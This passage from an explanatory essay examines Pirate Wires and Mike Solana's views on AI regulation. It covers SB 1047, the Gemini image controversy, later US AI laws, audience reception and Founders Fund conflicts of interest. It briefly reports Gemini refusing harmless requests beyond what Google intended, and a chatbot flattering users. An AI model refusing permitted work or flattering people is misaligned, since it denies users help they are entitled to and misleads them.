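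The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much liability developers already had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organization, that no rule of common law excuses a company because a computer caused the harm. If he was right, SB 1047 mostly spelled out an existing duty, and Ball exaggerated how much it would change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took a similar view in its analysis, calling the requirements "not onerous".

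Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His reasons, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), only partly match those of Pirate Wires. He worried about innovation and thought the rules were too strict for basic uses of large models. But he also objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". A law that answered this objection would have covered more developers. Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve".

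Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that the companies acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. He also cited the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. Pirate Wires had no good answer to the point about enforcement. Ball came closest when he told Lawfare after the veto that transparency about safety plans was "a good idea in general for the industry".

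### Gemini's images

Solana also objects to restrictions that AI companies impose on themselves, and his main example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that its image generator would not depict white people even when historical accuracy required it. When asked for images of Nazis, it produced almost exclusively Black ones, according to *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024). Google disabled the feature, and some critics called for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign (Kahn, 2024).

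Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests where that made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Critics outside the political right also found the results absurd. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who usually avoids culture-war subjects, wrote in Stratechery that "this is ridiculous".

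In *Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana added original reporting from interviews with unnamed employees. By his account, Gemini passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model, which rewrote it to add diversity. A request for a car mechanic might become a request for an Asian mechanic, a Black woman and a Native American man. Google had trained this smaller model on examples that another model produced from several pages of instructions about diversity. The image generator then checked the rewritten request against rules on self-harm, children and real people, made the pictures, and checked those too. One employee told Solana that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity.

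Solana also reported that colleagues had warned the team before the launch. His account is compatible with Google's, since the team could have ignored a warning without intending the result. He mainly blamed a lack of leadership rather than ideology, calling "woke lunacy" a symptom of a company that nobody was running, in which the HR department had filled the gap.

### Safety as censorship

Solana suggests that AI companies use the word "safety" to cover political censorship, though he makes this link more by association than by argument. He puts the word in quotation marks when describing Gemini's design, and in November 2023 he expected Altman's return to OpenAI to loosen restrictions that Solana regarded as censorship. Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World made a similar argument about SB 1047, claiming the bill would make companies "fight and censor their own customers".

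The obvious reply is that filtering opinions and preventing catastrophic misuse are different tasks. People who disagree about immigration can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make nerve gas. SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not mention bias, offence or misinformation. Its exemption for publicly available information would have protected most ordinary answers on controversial subjects.

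Solana's own reporting also supports the distinction. His sources said Google's Responsible AI team championed the diversity system, while they described the Trust and Safety team as pragmatic. A company could have removed the model that rewrote requests and kept the checks on self-harm and children.

But the two tasks overlap in practice. Both use tools such as hidden instructions, filters and training a model to refuse, and users usually can't tell which purpose a refusal serves. A company that fears lawsuits may also block harmless questions about chemistry along with dangerous ones. Once a company has a department that decides what its model may say, that department can block more topics. Solana has a good case for making companies publish their rules, though only a weak one for having no rules at all.

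Gemini is also an awkward example for someone who thinks AI risk is imaginary. Like the flattering chatbot that worried Solana in 2025, it behaved in a way its makers had not intended.

### Later laws and a Republican government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order cited as a problem a model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Companies could still sell other models to everyone else, but officials now had to decide what counted as neutral. Friedman's complaint about vague standards applies at least as well to neutrality as to "unreasonable risk".

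California passed a milder law, SB 53, that September. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and follow them, according to Equity's *California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53*. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The law resembles the part of SB 1047 that Ball had praised. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans, and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents, according to The Paypers (November 2026).

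The federal government went further in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) argued that the result was licensing in practice. Altman had proposed something close to this in 2023.

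It is unclear whether Pirate Wires has been as hostile to the Trump administration's measures as it was to SB 1047. Its stated objections in 2024 were to unelected officials, vague standards and political control of a new technology. All of these apply to the federal measures too, arguably more strongly, because SB 1047 would not have required developers to get government permission before releasing a model.

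## How the show was received

The podcast's audience seems modest, and journalists have paid much more attention to the newsletter and to Solana himself. Few have discussed his views on AI. The criticism most relevant to AI is that Solana works at Founders Fund, which has invested in several of the companies that Pirate Wires covers.

### The audience

In February 2026, Pirate Wires had an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Apple Podcasts, based on 120 ratings, or little more than one per episode. People who rate a podcast mostly like it already, so the average is evidence only that the show has some loyal listeners.

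Pirate Wires reached 64th place in Apple's American technology chart on 8 June 2025 and fell to 83rd the next day. On Spotify, it stayed between 44th and 46th in the same category from 26 June to 5 July. These are respectable places for a small company's show, but charts rank podcasts against each other and don't measure how many people listen. The Apple peak came two days after an episode on the quarrel between Donald Trump and Elon Musk, which was probably a bigger cause than interest in AI. The show also ranked 73rd in Canada on 10 April, in the middle of its eight-week break, so a place that low may not require many listeners.

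The newsletter has more than 100,000 subscribers. That figure probably counts everyone who gets it by email, though some accounts describe them all as paying readers. When Pirate Wires launched its website, Solana addressed free and paid subscribers separately. If 100,000 people paid $120 a year, subscriptions alone would bring in $12 million. Sacra's *The Free Press at $20M/year* estimates that The Free Press, Bari Weiss's much better-known publication, had 170,000 paying subscribers and about $20 million in annual revenue in September 2025. Pirate Wires would then be more than half as large, which is hard to reconcile with Solana's June 2024 essay *We Are the Media Now*, where he described the company as "technically succeeding".

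The size of Solana's audience is a poor guide to his influence, because he writes largely for people who run technology companies. In the same essay he told the heads of the most famous ones, "I know you all read this". He was boasting, but there is some evidence for the claim. Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, gave him an exclusive interview in May 2024 about leaving Bluesky, a rival social network. Musk reposted a Pirate Wires investigation of Wikipedia's editors that October. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan within a week of Brandon Gorrell's article about it. But all three examples involve Pirate Wires' written work. The podcast followed up the Dorsey interview by playing unreleased extracts.

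### What the press has said

The earliest substantial judgement was friendly and came before the podcast. In *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Suderman (2022) called the newsletter "irreverent, pointed" and described Solana as a critic of moralizing, pessimistic technology journalism.

Coverage became less friendly as the company grew. In July 2024, Zoë Bernard wrote in Business Insider about technology investors who had started their own media because they disliked what reporters said about them. The headline compared them to Fox News. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Bernard listed people and institutions that Pirate Wires had attacked, including Anthony Fauci, Disney, diversity activists at Google and the head of the broadcaster NPR, and wrote that Solana kept his "fiercest ire" for San Francisco's liberal politicians. The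 list does not include AI doomers. Longreads added, of technology billionaires in general, that losing the press's uncritical admiration "seems to have broken their brains". Bernard's examples from Pirate Wires were written articles, not podcast episodes.

Bernard also quoted Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund and a colleague of Solana's, who called Pirate Wires "techno-optimistic" and said that reading it was like "being inside Solana's brain". Solana had rejected the "techno-optimistic" label a month earlier, writing that he didn't consider it an insult but that it didn't fit someone who criticized technology companies all the time. In *Mike Solana on Exposing Government Corruption*, Joe Lonsdale (2024), who founded Palantir with Peter Thiel and others, called Pirate Wires one of the "most influential new media companies".

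Christopher Beam's profile in The Atlantic, published in October 2024, is mainly about Solana. Its opening paragraph, which appears in RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), lists more than a dozen of his opinions, including that fewer people should vote, that cats are bad and that the moon should be a state. None is about AI. Beam called Pirate Wires a "must-read among Silicon Valley's anti-woke crowd". The Atlantic's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, said on PBS the next month that Pirate Wires offered "really good insight into MAGA thinking" in Silicon Valley. Both men were recommending it as a guide to what a group of people believe, not endorsing its views.

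Other outlets have mostly labelled the publication in passing. Politico called it "libertarian-leaning", The Guardian a "conservative newsletter", and UnHerd, in an article defending Brutalist architecture, a "MAGA-adjacent website". Solana's remarks about politicians help explain the different labels. According to Beam, he has called Trump "the greatest clown in human history" and has also said that J. D. Vance would be "a great guy in the White House".

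The journalist Radley Balko was harsher in September 2025, calling Pirate Wires a "rich-people-backed platform" popular with the "heterodox right". He was responding to an article in which Harris Sockel, a Pirate Wires editor, had criticized him over Trump's asylum policy.

The podcast itself has attracted little criticism. It has used attacks on the company as material for episodes. An early 2024 episode, *Reacting To Our Hit Piece In Rolling Stone*, opened with an article by Miles Klee, billed in the show notes as "our first hit piece". When Solana was a guest on Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War*, the hosts introduced him as a leading voice of the "Tech Heretic" movement and asked about Thiel's influence and the future of the press.

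A factual mistake matters more than these labels to a reader judging Solana's reporting on AI. In June 2024, Pirate Wires reported on a Trump cryptocurrency, and X users attached a note to the story calling it "fake news". The note soon disappeared, but no evidence for the coin appeared at the time. The mistake doesn't discredit Solana's Gemini report, but it is a reason to want confirmation of that report, which relied on unnamed employees.

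### Whether Pirate Wires is independent

Beam raised the possibility that Silicon Valley's money influences Pirate Wires too much. Solana is also the marketing chief of Founders Fund, a venture firm, and critics doubt that someone paid to make the firm attractive to founders and investors can report freely on the same industry. Solana says Pirate Wires is fully independent and separate from his work for Founders Fund.

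Solana doesn't hide his job at Founders Fund, whose staff page gives his title and names him as the founder of Pirate Wires. He also argues that being open about bias is better than pretending to be neutral, writing that "the more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us". This is reasonable, but a reader who knows where Solana works may still not know which companies his employer owns shares in.

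Solana can also cite his criticism of large companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft as evidence of his independence. None of the three was on the portfolio list on Founders Fund's website in April 2024, although the list included DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Harsh coverage of companies in the firm's current portfolio would be better evidence.

*We Are the Media Now* gives critics stronger grounds to question Solana's independence than his job title does. In it, he asks technology leaders to buy subscriptions for their teams and to give him their scoops instead of "journalists who hate you", and he promises to defend them when they are "unjustly maligned". Trade reporters often depend on the people they cover for news, but they don't usually offer to take those people's side. Solana would depend on technology leaders even if Thiel never interfered.

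### The firm's AI investments

Founders Fund's April 2024 list includes OpenAI; Scale, which prepares data for training AI models; and Cognition, which makes an AI programmer. It also includes the defence company Anduril and the data-analysis company Palantir, which both sell AI systems to governments.

Founders Fund was not always enthusiastic about the AI boom. According to The Information's *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale, Reflecting AI Divide*, it agreed in January 2023 to buy OpenAI shares at a $29 billion valuation. It bought no more when a new sale late that year valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and it largely avoided generative AI companies. The Information's *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* reported, however, that at its annual meeting in September 2025 the firm told investors it was concentrating on a few large bets, including OpenAI and the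 data-centre builder Crusoe.

In February 2026, Founders Fund helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Three months later, the firm raised $6 billion to invest in mature companies. About $1.5 billion of that came from its own senior managers and employees, including Thiel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026). It is unclear whether Solana contributed.

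| Company | Founders Fund's involvement | Examples of Pirate Wires coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed to buy shares in January 2023 | Newsletter on the board crisis, November 2023; podcast episodes 53, 54 and 93 |
| Scale | In the portfolio by April 2024 | Essay defending its chief executive, June 2024 |
| Anduril | In the portfolio by April 2024 | Interview with its founder, September 2024 |
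| Palantir | Early investor | Eleven minutes of episode 95, June 2025 |
| Anthropic | Helped to lead the February 2026 investment | Newsletter on its ties to effective altruism, November 2023 |

These dates partly support the critics. When Solana wrote in November 2023 that he had wanted Altman to win, his employer had a stake in OpenAI that had roughly tripled in value and might have become worthless if the staff had left. Solana explained the OpenAI directors' conduct by their incentives, so he can't easily object when readers consider his own.

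However, the investments don't explain his opinions very well. His complaints go back to 2014, and in the months when he was angriest about doomers, his firm was mostly staying out of generative AI. Since 2026 the firm has had a large stake in Anthropic, which has called for a way to slow AI development. If Solana were simply promoting the portfolio, he would now have a reason to be kinder to doomers.

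### What Solana has disclosed

The show notes for the podcast's episodes on OpenAI and Palantir don't mention that Founders Fund had invested in either company, although some of them name the show's advertiser. The hosts may have mentioned the investments on air, and regular listeners would know that Solana works at Founders Fund. Still, it would have been easy to disclose the investments in the notes.

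The clearest omission is in a written piece, *We Are the Media Now*, which opens by defending Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale, against two critical articles in TechCrunch. Wang had said that his company would not consider race or sex in hiring. Solana called the articles "hit jobs" and used them to show why the industry needed Pirate Wires. He didn't tell readers that Founders Fund had invested in Scale. His opinion of Wang's hiring policy was probably sincere, since he had held similar views for years, but a newspaper would normally declare this kind of conflict.

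Five months later he handled a similar conflict much better. In November 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Kalshi, an American betting market, had paid social media personalities to disparage its rival Polymarket after the FBI raided the home of Polymarket's chief executive. Solana began the article, *Kalshi Paid Influencers to Target Polymarket CEO After FBI Raid*, by calling himself "almost laughably conflicted". He explained that Polymarket paid for mentions on the podcast and ads in the newsletter, and that Founders Fund had invested in it. He said the conflicts had at first made him reluctant to publish.

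The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk (2024) called the article "a bombshell of a story" and repeated its disclosure. In December, TechCrunch reported that Kalshi's chief executive had admitted, in a podcast segment that was later deleted, to enlisting influencers against Polymarket. So Solana's story was accurate, and although it helped both his advertiser and his employer's investment, the disclosure let readers judge it. The same disclosure at the top of his articles on OpenAI and Scale would answer much of the criticism.

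### Replies from people who worry about AI

Few AI safety researchers, effective altruists or Rationalists seem to have replied to Pirate Wires by name. The main exception is Hendrycks, but his exchange with Gorrell was about a conflict of interest, not the podcast or its view of AI risk. Kelsey Piper and Liv Boeree were willing to appear on the show, so not everyone on that side shuns it.

Researchers may have stayed silent because the podcast rarely discusses AI risk at length, and Solana's fullest case, the November 2023 newsletter, is mostly about the doomers' psychology. A researcher who wanted to answer the accelerationists had better targets in Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto was much more widely read, and Andrew Ng, who could argue about the technology as an expert. Some researchers may also have thought that replying to jokes about popes and scriptures would only make them look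 humourless. None of this implies that they had no answer, and their silence isn't evidence that Solana's arguments are too weak to deserve one.

Political reporters have judged Pirate Wires by its treatment of Trump, San Francisco and diversity programmes, which is fair given how much of its output concerns them. As a result, Solana has seldom had to defend his claims about AI in public against someone who knows the subject well.
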